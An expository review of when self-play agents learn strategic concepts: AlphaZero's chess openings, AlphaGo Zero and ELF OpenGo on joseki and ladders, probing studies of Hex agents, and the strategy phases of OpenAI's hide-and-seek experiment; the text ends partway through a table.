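AlphaZero's opening preferences hardly change for the first 25,000 training steps. Most of the familiar opening moves then gain probability between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, only 3.5% of training. The network goes from treating 1. e4 as one move among many to fully adopting it within about 10,000 steps, and it adopts 1. d4 in the same period.

Black's replies change just as quickly. After 1. e4, Black also has 20 legal moves, and the four most familiar replies (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) together start with 20% of the probability, the share they would get by chance. By the end of the burst they have about 80%.

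After 1. e4 e5, AlphaZero quickly raised the probability of both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 as replies for White. It then abandoned 2. d4 almost as fast as it had taken it up, and 2. Nf3 became its standard move. The well-known human objection to 2. d4 is that Black takes the pawn, White's queen usually takes back, and Black then gains time by attacking the queen with a knight. AlphaZero may have dropped the move once it learned that Black can exploit an exposed queen, but McGrath and colleagues do not examine the cause. A researcher who looked only at the final network might never notice that AlphaZero had once taken up 2. d4.

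The burst begins while AlphaZero is still learning the value of the pieces, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that this learning makes the burst possible. A good first move gives White only a small advantage. If both players later give away pieces, that advantage rarely affects the result, so training does little to favor 1. e4 over a poor move such as 1. f3. Once the players stop losing pieces carelessly, better openings start to win more games. The journal version presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is that the two changes happen at nearly the same time.

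After 60,000 training steps, AlphaZero refines its openings for hundreds of thousands more. Some important choices emerge only in this period, including one that differs between training runs.

### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest and most studied openings in chess. It starts 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, and White's bishop now attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black has 30 legal replies, and two are especially popular. With 3...a6, Black attacks the bishop with a pawn, so White must either retreat the bishop or exchange it for the knight. With 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, Black ignores the bishop and attacks White's pawn on e4.

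McGrath and colleagues compared the priors of four networks in this position after a million training steps. The networks came from runs with different random seeds.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on 3...a6 and two on the Berlin. None of them divided its probability evenly between the two moves, although many strong players now regard them as equally good. All four runs gave other replies a total of only 5% to 7%.

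These low figures also show that randomness alone doesn't keep a prior broad. The training games contain noise and sampled moves in this position too, yet the priors remain concentrated on one reply. Randomness may have more effect on the first move, where an inferior choice does less harm and the search is less likely to reject it.

In the run that McGrath and colleagues plot in detail, AlphaZero adopted the Berlin after around 100,000 steps, well after the main burst. The learning rate also fell for the first time at 100,000 steps, which may have influenced the timing.

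Four runs are too few to show how likely each outcome is. If each run has the same chance of choosing the Berlin, a result of two out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for that chance. McGrath and colleagues chose this example because people consider the two moves equivalent. They report many other positions in which the preferred line differs between runs, but they do not say what fraction of openings this affects.

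### How chance decides between near-equal moves

The way AlphaZero's search distributes its simulations could explain why a network would give one of two equally good moves a probability of around 90%. If two moves have the same average value, only the search's bonus separates them, and the search visits them roughly in proportion to their priors. With priors of 60% and 40%, the moves get about 480 and 320 of the 800 simulations, and training then pulls the priors towards the same 60% and 40%. Nothing in this process restores an even split, so a preference that arose by accident can persist, and later accidents can add to it.

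A small difference in estimated value makes the preference grow. Suppose the odds in favour of the Berlin rise by 5% each time AlphaZero updates the network that plays its games, which happens every 1,000 steps. Starting from even odds, the Berlin would have 92% of the probability after 50 updates. The difference in value might be tiny, or it might be an error in the network's estimates. As the preference grows, AlphaZero also plays fewer games with the other move, so it has less evidence to correct a mistake. Noise in the search still makes it try the neglected move occasionally, which should restore a move that is clearly better but may do little for one that is only equal.

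On this account, a prior of 90% may reflect a slight advantage that training has amplified many times, so it does not mean that the network evaluates the move as much stronger. McGrath and colleagues do not test this mechanism. Restarting several runs from the same early checkpoint, with different random choices afterwards, would show when a network's preference for one reply becomes fixed.

The rules of the game still determine which moves are close enough in strength for chance to decide between them. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and on a version without castling, the move that brings the king to safety behind its pawns. The ordinary-chess network strongly preferred the Berlin. White's main answer to the Berlin is to castle, so removing castling changes the opening completely, and the network trained without it did not prefer any line after 1. e4 as strongly.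 The entropy of its play over the next 20 plies was equivalent to about 3.9 equally likely moves per ply, compared with 3.3 in ordinary chess. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the Berlin-playing network may not be independent of the four in the table.

### The Berlin defence among human players

Human players have also moved back and forth between these two replies. The Berlin is named after the players in that city who analysed it in the 19th century. *The Berlin Defence (Ruy López)*, by the chess historian Edward Winter, reproduces analysis from as early as 1843. By 1874 the English writer W. N. Potter was calling the defence rare and complaining about the "monotonous reiteration" of 3...a6.

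Opinion on 3...a6 was also unsettled. Winter's *Why ‘Morphy’s Defence’?* includes a comparison of four editions of one openings handbook. The 1874 edition called 3...a6 "the best defence", the 1882 edition reported that players now thought it unnecessary to play the move immediately, and the 1888 edition called it "the safest defence". In 1886, Johannes Zukertort played the Berlin eight times in the first official world championship match.

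The Berlin then came to be seen as passive, and top players rarely used it after the early 20th century. Vladimir Kramnik revived it in 2000, when he challenged Garry Kasparov for the world title. He played it in four games, drew them all, and won the match 8½ to 6½. In the main line the players exchange queens early. Black can no longer castle and has doubled pawns, but White finds it hard to make progress. Kramnik thought White stood slightly better in this endgame but that Black could hold a draw.

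The Berlin had been known for more than 150 years, so the change was in how well players could handle the positions that followed it. Human players also copy successful rivals, and the Berlin spread quickly among grandmasters after the match. The chess writer Raymond Keene notes that it has become one of the main lines of modern theory and has also "found favour with" AlphaZero. In two of the four runs, however, AlphaZero settled on 3...a6.

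## Go: corner sequences and the late learning of ladders

In three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero found several opening sequences that human Go players had developed, and it later replaced at least one of them with a variation of its own. The dates for these sequences come from one training run. AlphaGo Zero took much longer to learn ladders, a way of capturing stones that people usually learn as beginners. Researchers later found similar trouble with ladders in ELF OpenGo, an open copy of AlphaZero, and measured it throughout one run.

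### Corners and ladders on the board

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround.

Games usually open in the corners, where the edges of the board help to enclose territory. A joseki is a standard corner sequence that players regard as fair to both sides. Players name corner points by their distance from the two edges, so the 4-4 point is on the fourth line from each. In the 3-3 invasion, White has a stone on the 4-4 point and Black plays diagonally beneath it, on the 3-3 point. Black gets a small, safe territory in the corner, and White gets a wall of stones facing the centre, which may help in later fights. Whether the exchange is fair depends on the value of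 the wall, which may become clear only much later in the game.

A ladder is a chase that zigzags diagonally across the board. Black reduces a white stone to one liberty, threatening to capture it. White extends to that point, which gives the group two liberties. Black fills one, White extends at a right angle to the last extension, and the pattern repeats. If nothing is in the way, the group runs out of liberties at the edge and Black captures all of it. If a white stone already stands on the path, the group can connect to it and escape, leaving Black's chasing stones badly exposed. A ladder from one 4-4 point to the 4-4 point in the opposite corner crosses twelve rows and twelve columns, so White extends 24 times and Black replies 24 times, for a total of 48 plies.

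### What AlphaGo Zero learned in three days

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's play at five points in a run of 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps.

| Hours of training | What AlphaGo Zero played | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Greedy captures, much like a human beginner | One game |
| 10 | A weak corner move, more often than any other corner sequence | Counts from self-play |
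| 19 | The basics of life-and-death, influence and territory | One game |
| 47 | The 3-3 invasion, more often than any other corner sequence | Counts from self-play |
| 70 | A balanced game with several battles, won by half a point | One game |

Life-and-death means judging whether a surrounded group can permanently avoid capture. The published plots of favoured sequences include a stone on the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board, which was probably the weak move at 10 hours. Some time after 47 hours, AlphaGo Zero began to prefer a variation that human players had not known.

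The early focus on captures resembles the early learning of material in chess. The same untested explanation may apply, because each capture removes stones that would have counted for the opponent.

The single games show how AlphaGo Zero played at a given time, but not when it acquired a skill. It may have learned about territory long before 19 hours of training. The counts are more reliable because each covers a whole iteration of self-play, or 25,000 games.

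Silver and colleagues also recorded when each of five human joseki first occurred in self-play. The joseki are 6 to 12 moves long, so they are very unlikely to have first appeared by chance. If both players moved at random, the first six stones in a nine-by-nine corner would match a given six-move joseki or its mirror image less than once in 100 billion corners. The whole run contained only about 20 million corners, so the network must already have been choosing some of the right moves more often than a random player would.

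Even so, AlphaGo Zero seldom played these five joseki. The most common reached a frequency of only about 0.4%, and the rarest stayed near 0.0025%. The sequences it favoured at some stage were only the most common of a great many. They were also uncommon, peaking at roughly 0.05% to 3.5%, probably because a sequence counts only if every move matches.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. Its corner preferences therefore kept changing after it had become stronger than the best human players. Similarly, in chess, AlphaZero took up 2. d4 after 1. e4 e5 and soon dropped it. The training settings may have affected the timing in Go as well. At 400,000 steps, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value. If the steps were evenly spaced, this happened at about 41 hours, shortly before the time given for the 3-3 invasion.

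We don't know whether the order would repeat. Silver and colleagues trained a second, larger network for 40 days but did not publish a matching timeline. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Silver says the network discovered joseki over those 40 days, but the published dates all come from the three-day run.

There is even less evidence on ladders. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned them much later than other basic concepts, and call this surprising. They don't say when in training this happened or give an error rate.

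### Why ladders might be hard to learn

Tree search is poorly suited to long forced sequences, as Facebook AI (2019) pointed out when it released new results on ELF OpenGo. Even if each correct move has a high probability, the probability of finding all of them in a row is low. If the prior gives each correct move in a 48-ply ladder a probability of 90%, the whole line has a probability of 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. At 99% per move, this rises to about 62%. The calculation is simplified, because the search also uses value estimates, but it shows how the search could miss long ladders for most of training and then begin to read them quite suddenly.

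The network's design is another likely cause. Like AlphaZero's chess network, AlphaGo Zero uses convolutions, layers in which each point receives information only from the points next to it. A network therefore needs at least twelve layers to connect the two ends of the 48-ply ladder. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39, so distance alone does not prevent it from learning ladders. The difficulty may be that each layer has its own parameters. A convolution applies the same rule everywhere on the board, but what one layer learns about continuing a ladder does not automatically carry over to the next. Facebook AI suspects that each extra length of ladder requires extra training.

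The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* says that people can learn a ladder's repeating pattern from a few examples and extend it across the board, but that AlphaGo Zero could not extrapolate in the same way. Teachers also show human beginners ladders early, which may partly explain why people learn them earlier in their training than AlphaGo Zero did.

Self-play may add to the delay. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a 2017 discussion on the Computer-go mailing list, one contributor argued that understanding ladders matters less when the opponent doesn't understand them either, because the result of each ladder is then close to a coin toss. The same contributor thought that ladders were hard to learn in small steps, whereas a program can start with simple life-and-death problems and move on to harder ones. However, ladders that start near the edge are short, so easy examples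 exist. Weak opposition also cannot explain why a very strong program would still make mistakes with ladders.

### Ladder errors in ELF OpenGo

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested a 20-block network on ladders throughout its training, which started from random play and ran for 1.5 million steps, using about 20 million games. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, took the decisive position from each, and rotated and reflected it to get eight versions.

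The network's error rate fluctuated widely. It tended to fall while the learning rate stayed constant, rise after each cut, and then fall again. The network still made mistakes late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced but did not eliminate them.

Limited search is therefore part of the problem, though four times as much search did not solve it. The fluctuations make it hard to say when the network learned ladders, because the error rate can cross the same threshold several times. The program would probably have a lower error rate in ordinary games, since Tian and colleagues describe the test positions as difficult ladders. The eight versions of each position are not independent, so the sample is effectively closer to 100 positions than to 800.

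An earlier ELF OpenGo prototype also had trouble with ladders, yet it won all 20 games against four leading professionals. At least with a large search, it could play at a superhuman level without having mastered a tactic that beginners learn. Most of these programs' strength evidently does not depend on understanding ladders, which may help to explain why they can learn them so late.

In the same run, the network learned the opening only slightly more slowly than the later stages of the game. Tian and colleagues measured how often it agreed with their prototype on moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180, and the two later stages improved at almost the same rate. They had expected the network to learn the endgame first and the opening last, because the result of a game is easiest to predict near the end. These measurements cast doubt on that explanation. They attributed the opening's lag to overfitting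 early in the run, when the network fitted a narrow set of games too closely. Facebook AI claimed in its announcement that ELF OpenGo learns "in the opposite direction of human players", which is stronger than these results support.

ELF OpenGo replicates the finding about ladders in a system that closely follows AlphaZero, though some settings differ. For example, it generated about 13 games per training step, compared with 30 for AlphaZero and 7 for AlphaGo Zero. Three networks from two organisations have now had difficulty with ladders, so the cause is probably not an unlucky random seed. But all three combine convolutions with tree search, so we cannot tell from these results which of the two is responsible. Tian and colleagues did not publish a timeline for joseki, so we also cannot tell from their run whether AlphaGo Zero's order of corner sequences would repeat.

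### Leela Zero and KataGo

Leela Zero, an open project run on computing power from volunteers, is not another independent repetition, for two reasons given in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020). Bugs slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of the run, and the project later trained partly on games from stronger ELF OpenGo networks. Any similarity to ELF OpenGo after that point could come from the shared data. Wu's comparison also covers only Leela Zero's playing strength, not its knowledge of ladders or joseki.

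KataGo, Wu's program, starts from random play but receives information about ladders as input. Three sets of input values mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, one for the current position and one for each of the previous two. A fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Ordinary code works out the ladders, so the network only has to learn how to use this information. KataGo therefore can't show when self-play would discover ladders on its own.

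Wu's experiments with KataGo give a rough idea of how much the missing knowledge weakens play. Wu trained a version without the ladder inputs, the other inputs specific to Go, or two small rules about passing. After about two days of training, its Elo rating was 1,168, compared with 1,329 for the normal version. The normal version had reached 1,168 with about two-thirds as much training. Ladder information can explain only part of this gap, because Wu removed everything together. Removing only the ladder inputs would measure their effect more directly.

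KataGo also has layers that summarise the whole board, and these improved learning mainly in the later part of the two-day comparison. They compute averages and maximum values, which give the network wider context but do not trace the path of a ladder. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that a second KataGo run reached about the strength of ELF OpenGo, but this is not evidence that the two programs learned skills in the same order.

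### A network that can see the whole board

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the network design more directly in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They compared a ten-block convolutional network with one that had Transformer blocks in place of three of the ten. In a Transformer block, each point on the board can use information from every other point at once. Both networks trained on the same million games played by strong humans.

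Ju and colleagues then trained a probe on each network to predict whether the player under attack in a ladder would escape. Across 166,500 test ladders, the probe was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed network. These figures are better than they look because they counted uncertain predictions as wrong, so a probe that learned nothing and always answered near zero would score 0%.

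This experiment is the best evidence that the convolutional design contributes to the problem, because search played no part in the test and both networks learned from the same games. It also weakens the argument about ignorant opponents, since strong human players understand ladders. But strong players often see that a ladder will fail and avoid it, so complete ladders may be rare in their games. The experiment does not show when networks learn ladders, because Ju and colleagues tested only fully trained networks. They also did not train these 19-by-19 networks by self-play.

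Later work has not filled this gap. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's ladder errors as an example of what AlphaZero-like programs get wrong, and Plaat repeats AlphaGo Zero's joseki timeline without new runs. To find out whether the design causes the delay, researchers could train convolutional and mixed networks by self-play from several seeds and test every checkpoint on ladders of different lengths. If Facebook AI is right, the convolutional networks should learn short ladders first and gradually learn longer ones.

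### How professionals changed their openings

Professionals used to consider the 3-3 invasion a poor choice early in the game, because the textbook sequence gave the opponent too strong a wall. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it kept the corner territory and gave away less influence. By the time DeepMind (2017) described the idea in April 2017, at least one professional had already tried it in an official game. A month later, Lin (2017) wrote in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that such an invasion would once have been ridiculed.

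AlphaGo came to play the early 3-3 invasion more often. The professional Michael Redmond, quoted by the American Go Association, counted it in two of the 60 online games that AlphaGo played as "Master", but about 40 in a later series of 50 games against itself. These versions came from a program that had first learned from human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Both came to favour the invasion, which suggests that the move's strength explains the preference better than the starting point does. However, the two programs share much of their design, so they are not fully independent.

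It is harder to measure how far human joseki changed. *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019), a forum count of professional games, includes a response to what players had begun to call the "AlphaGo" enclosure, which occurred about once every 40 games. The count has no earlier figures for comparison.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers the first moves of 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, and then the rate of change fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The measure compares each year only with the one before, so this fall doesn't show that players returned to their old openings. The same pattern appeared in moves 3 to 5, and no major new family of openings emerged. But these moves mostly decide which corner points players occupy, so joseki can change without affecting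 them. A 3-3 invasion, for example, often comes later, after the same first moves as before.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to rate 5.8 million decisions from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. Players also began leaving known sequences earlier. Before the change, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

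Memorised joseki explain only part of this improvement. Shin and colleagues found that 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved, as did the moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Judging moves with KataGo may favour players who study with similar programs, but the timing of the improvement is hard to explain without AI. *Computers and chess masters* reviews a natural experiment in which Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

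Human games played since about 2017 are therefore not an independent record of what people discover. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ELF OpenGo with professional games from 2011 to 2015. The network's agreement with the human moves levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 steps, less than a tenth of the way through training, but its playing strength kept rising.

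## Hex: whether search or the network finds a concept first

In the board game Hex, AlphaZero's tree search starts to play by a concept before probes can detect it in the network. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) found this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* by testing the network's encoding and the agent's behavior at the same checkpoints. Their main results come from one training run, and they repeated the analysis on three others with networks of different sizes.

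### Bridges and dead cells

Hex players take turns placing black and white stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain. Stones never move or leave the board. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so there are no draws.

Building a chain one touching stone at a time is slow and easy to block. Seymour's *Hex*, a strategy guide, gives a 9-by-9 example in which White has stones on c6 (column c, row 6) and e5. The stones don't touch, but both touch the empty cells d5 and d6. If Black takes one of these cells, White can take the other and connect the stones, so Black cannot separate them even by moving first. Players call this pattern a bridge.

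*A handicap strategy for Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2015) defines an empty cell as dead if the colour of a stone there cannot change the winner, however the players fill the rest of the board. Suppose White also holds d6 in the example, Black holds d4, and d5 and its other two neighbours, c5 and e4, are empty. A black chain through d5 would have to join two of c5, d4 and e4, but d4 already touches the other two, so the chain can skip d5. White doesn't need d5 either, because c5 already touches White's stone at c6 and e4 touches the one at e5, so a move at d5 is wasted for either player.

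Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from guides for human players:

| Group | Concepts | Use in play |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Keep separated stones connected |
| Edge | Edge template | Connect a stone to the player's own side |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, ladder escape | Stop a run of forced moves along an edge, or break through with a stone placed ahead |
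| Negative | Dead cells, captured cells | Avoid wasting moves |

Captured cells come in groups. If the opponent plays in one, the owner can reply in another and make the opponent's stone useless.

### The agents

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 to study how playing strength depends on computing power. The conventional program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so it provides a fixed standard for comparison. The fastest agent to approach perfect play on the 9-by-9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card.

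Unlike the chess and Go programs, these agents use small, fully connected networks, so the design doesn't encode which cells are neighbours. Their search also uses only 64 nodes and gives the network's prior much less weight than usual. The lower weight may help the search find moves that the network doesn't suggest, which could increase the search's lead.

The main agent that Lovering and colleagues studied has eight layers of 512 neurons. Playing Black, it beat MoHex in 92.2% of games, although Black moves first and should always win with perfect play. The other three networks have two, four and eight layers. Each run has about 20 checkpoints. The researchers used three random seeds for their probes and tests but did not retrain the main agent from another seed.

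### Separating knowledge from use

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its stones scattered elsewhere. They trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two apart. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the network's response. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no longer make sense as Hex positions.

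They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A probe that scored 90% on normal boards and 70% on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 20 points. This control suits Jones's networks particularly well because nothing in a fully connected network distinguishes real neighbours from shuffled ones before training, so its selectivity should be about zero. Ladder concepts had low selectivity because probes could detect them easily even on shuffled boards. They may be easy to detect because they occur only along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements.

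The behavioural tests put the agent in positions where it must use the concept or lose. In the bridge example, suppose c6 already connects to one of White's sides and e5 to the other, while Black's chains reach the bridge from both directions. If Black plays d5, White must reply at d6, which wins at once, because otherwise Black takes d6 and wins. The researchers built 100 such positions for each of the seven positive concepts, and larger patterns could require several correct replies.

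The positions have to be forced because AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one. In one winning position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. It also passed fewer tests when the opponent had no immediate threat, probably because it could ignore the bridge and still win later.

For the two negative concepts, the agent passed if it avoided the useless cells for the rest of the game. At the end of training, it still played in the useless cells in about 25% of tests. This is weak evidence that it didn't understand the concepts, because a wasted move makes no difference once the result is certain. Seymour makes a similar exception for human players, who may have to fill captured cells to finish a won game if the opponent refuses to resign.

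### Search improves first

With search, the agent's pass rates on the positive concepts began to rise about halfway through training. The network's own preferred moves improved later. By the end, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win.

Lovering and colleagues also compared when scores on the behavioural tests and the probes first rose 5% above their starting values. Scores on the behavioural tests rose first, most clearly for the internal concepts, and both sets of scores levelled off near the end of training. They concluded that search discovers a concept and the network then learns it while learning to predict the search's moves. The network might instead have learned from the results of games to recognise bridges, and then guided the search towards them.

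The tests favor search, however. In the bridge test, the correct move wins the game immediately, and the search can detect the win from the rules. A search that tried every empty cell would pass without any knowledge of bridges. The agent's search evidently didn't do this reliably early in training, perhaps because its value estimates led it to explore other moves. Even so, the result mainly shows that looking ahead helps when a win is close, and search might not be first to discover a plan that takes 20 moves to work.

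The behavioural tests and the probes also use different scales, so a 5% rise in pass rate doesn't necessarily reflect as much learning as a 5% rise in probe accuracy. Their boards differ too, since the behavioural tests used only patterns already connected to the edges, while the probe results also included isolated patterns. Comparing search with the network's own moves avoids both problems, because both were tested on the same positions with the same pass rule. This comparison is therefore the better evidence that search improves first.

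Lovering and colleagues also used a more gradual measure, which was how often the correct move scored at least one standard deviation above the average move. This frequency rose somewhat before the agent began passing more tests by choosing the correct move. They estimate that the agent's partial knowledge of the bridge became usable about 60% of the way through training.

These percentages probably count checkpoints, which Jones saved at exponentially increasing amounts of computation. If the checkpoints covered a ten-thousandfold range, the middle one would come after only 1% of the total computation. A concept that seems to appear halfway through training may therefore have appeared very early when measured by computation.

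### Does the network learn from search?

The timing alone doesn't prove that the network learned these concepts from search. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When Search Teaches Style*, using 9-by-9 Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and 19-by-19 Go. In some training runs, handwritten rules restricted the search to urgent tactical moves whenever they found any. The network never received these rules as input. The researchers then removed the rules and tested the agents with an ordinary search of 32 simulations.

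Across three seeds, agents trained with the rules found necessary defensive moves in 26.3% of Gomoku tests, compared with 13.8% for agents trained without them. In Go, the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%. The networks therefore learned some of what the rules provided during search, but not all of it, since switching the rules back on raised success to nearly 100% in both games. In a separate test of one Gomoku seed, the advantage of training with the rules was 17.3 percentage points on familiar patterns but only 1.3 on new ones. This suggests the network had learned particular shapes more than a general rule.

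The experiment supports the idea that a network can absorb behaviour from search, although people provided the guidance. Training was short, at about 1,300 games per run in Go, so a longer run might transfer more of the behaviour.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained agents to play Hex on a 7-by-7 board without tree search. Each agent looked one move ahead, usually chose the position with the best estimated value, and used that estimate as a training target. Across 20 seeds, these agents made fewer errors on average than AlphaZero agents trained with five seeds at each search size.

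Whether search or the network acquires a concept first may therefore depend more on AlphaZero's design than on Hex itself. But even looking one move ahead can reveal an immediate win before the network recognises the pattern. Boige and colleagues did not test individual concepts, so we don't know whether their agents acquired them in the same order.

### More than one learning date

The complete agent can therefore learn a concept earlier in training than its network does. On the 9-by-9 board, Jones found that an agent trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until almost no search remained. An early checkpoint with a large search can thus play as well as a later checkpoint with a small one. A larger search would probably also make an agent pass the concept tests earlier, though Lovering and colleagues did not vary its size.

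Claims about when an agent learned something should therefore state how much search it used. The chess probes show when knowledge appears in the network alone, while counts of AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences show when behaviour appears in the network and search combined. Even the network may not learn a concept at a single point in training, because its two outputs can be inconsistent. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) notes that AlphaZero can learn sophisticated concepts and still make conflicting predictions about moves and values.

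### Where the network represents a concept

Lovering and colleagues call a pattern short-term if using it is enough to win, usually because it already connects to the player's edges, and long-term if it is useful but not yet enough to win. A bridge can be either, depending on the rest of the board.

Probes detected short-term patterns best in the final layers throughout training, and by the end they detected long-term patterns best in the middle layers. The researchers report the same result for the two- and four-layer networks, although a two-layer network has no clear middle layer.

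They suggest that short-term patterns may need more layers because the network has to check the whole route to the edges. These patterns also determine the next move, so the network may represent them close to its output. The probes may instead detect a winning position, not the pattern itself, since a bridge connected to both edges wins the game and the final layers have to predict the winner. Comparing won positions with and without a bridge would help separate these explanations.

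The main network also had to learn the shape of the board. Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights for each cell and found that the weights for neighbouring cells gradually became more similar. The neighbours inferred from this similarity nearly matched the real ones by the 15th of 20 checkpoints. The network's knowledge of the board began to improve at about the same time as the other concepts, after the first gains in the behavioural tests. The search could use bridges earlier because it had the rules of the game, which specify which cells touch.

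### Limits of the board and the concept list

Lovering and colleagues found no obvious order among the concepts themselves; simple and complex ones developed in parallel. The small board and widely spaced checkpoints may partly explain this. Jones found that with each one-row increase in board size, agents needed about four times as much computing to begin improving and seven times as much to reach perfect play. If this continued up to 13-by-13, the ratio of the second amount to the first would be about nine times larger than on a 9-by-9 board. Concepts that appear together on the small board might then appear at different times on the larger one.

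A larger board could also reduce the search's lead. An empty 13-by-13 board has 169 cells, so a 64-node search could not try every first move. Ju and colleagues found that a network for 19-by-19 Hex could pick out winning connections and patterns similar to bridges, which suggests that such concepts still matter on large boards. They examined selected positions from a trained network, so their results don't show whether search used these patterns first.

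The concept list also favours patterns with a clear local reply. Seymour teaches other skills, such as blocking from a distance and making one move that both threatens a connection and helps a ladder escape. These may require the agent to judge a position long before the game ends. A small search would be less likely to find them without help from the network, so they would better test whether search usually finds a concept before the network does.

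## Hide-and-seek: six phases of strategy and counter-strategy

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, two teams of agents went through six phases as each side learned to counter the other's latest strategy. Hiders learned to build forts, seekers learned to climb into them with ramps, and hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues ran the experiment at the AI company OpenAI and described it in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Their main result is based on three training runs. Later studies reproduced the first four phases, but in a larger version of one room, most ordinary runs stalled before the fourth.

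### A reward for staying out of sight

The agents play in a simulated physical environment, a square area 18 metres wide. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. At least three of the boxes are long enough to serve as walls. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see what is in a 135-degree cone in front of them, unless something blocks the view.

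Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation period, when the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Agents lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

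All the agents share one network, but each acts on its own observations and memory. Agents with separate networks also went through all six phases, but took more episodes. The training method, proximal policy optimization, makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the value function predicted, and limits how much one update can change the policy. The agents don't use tree search, so the question from Hex of whether search or the network finds a concept first doesn't apply.

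### From chasing to box surfing

At first, seekers learn to chase and hiders learn to run away. The hiders do badly, since the whole team loses its reward if even one hider is visible. They would benefit from anything that blocks the seekers' view for longer than running does.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build forts. During the preparation period, they push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside. They often divide the work, with each hider bringing its own box. Chasing doesn't work against a closed fort, so the seekers need a way to get over it.

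The seekers take another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. Within about 10 million more, the hiders learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there, and build their fort far away. The hiders may have learned this quickly because they had already spent about 85 million episodes moving and locking boxes. The seekers had to learn a longer sequence of new actions before a ramp was useful to them.

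Baker and colleagues expected progress to stop there, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, so an agent that holds the box beneath it moves the box too. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the researchers had not expected box surfing.

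In the sixth phase, the hiders lock every box and ramp before they build. Teams of two lock 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three lock 36% more. But the hiders' reward keeps falling after they discover this defence. Baker and colleagues think small teams often run out of time to lock everything, so the defence only partly prevents surfing.

The rules of the game determine much of this order, though not how long agents take to find each counter-strategy or whether they find it at all in a given run. Seekers have little use for a ramp until there is a fort to enter, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers use them.

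### How the researchers dated the phases

Reward is a poor measure of the agents' progress because it rises and falls as the advantage shifts between the teams. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, during the preparation period and over the whole episode.

| Phase | Start (million episodes) | Sign in the object records |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | 0 | None |
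| Fort building | About 25 | Hiders move and lock more boxes during preparation |
| Ramp use | About 100 | Ramps move more after preparation |
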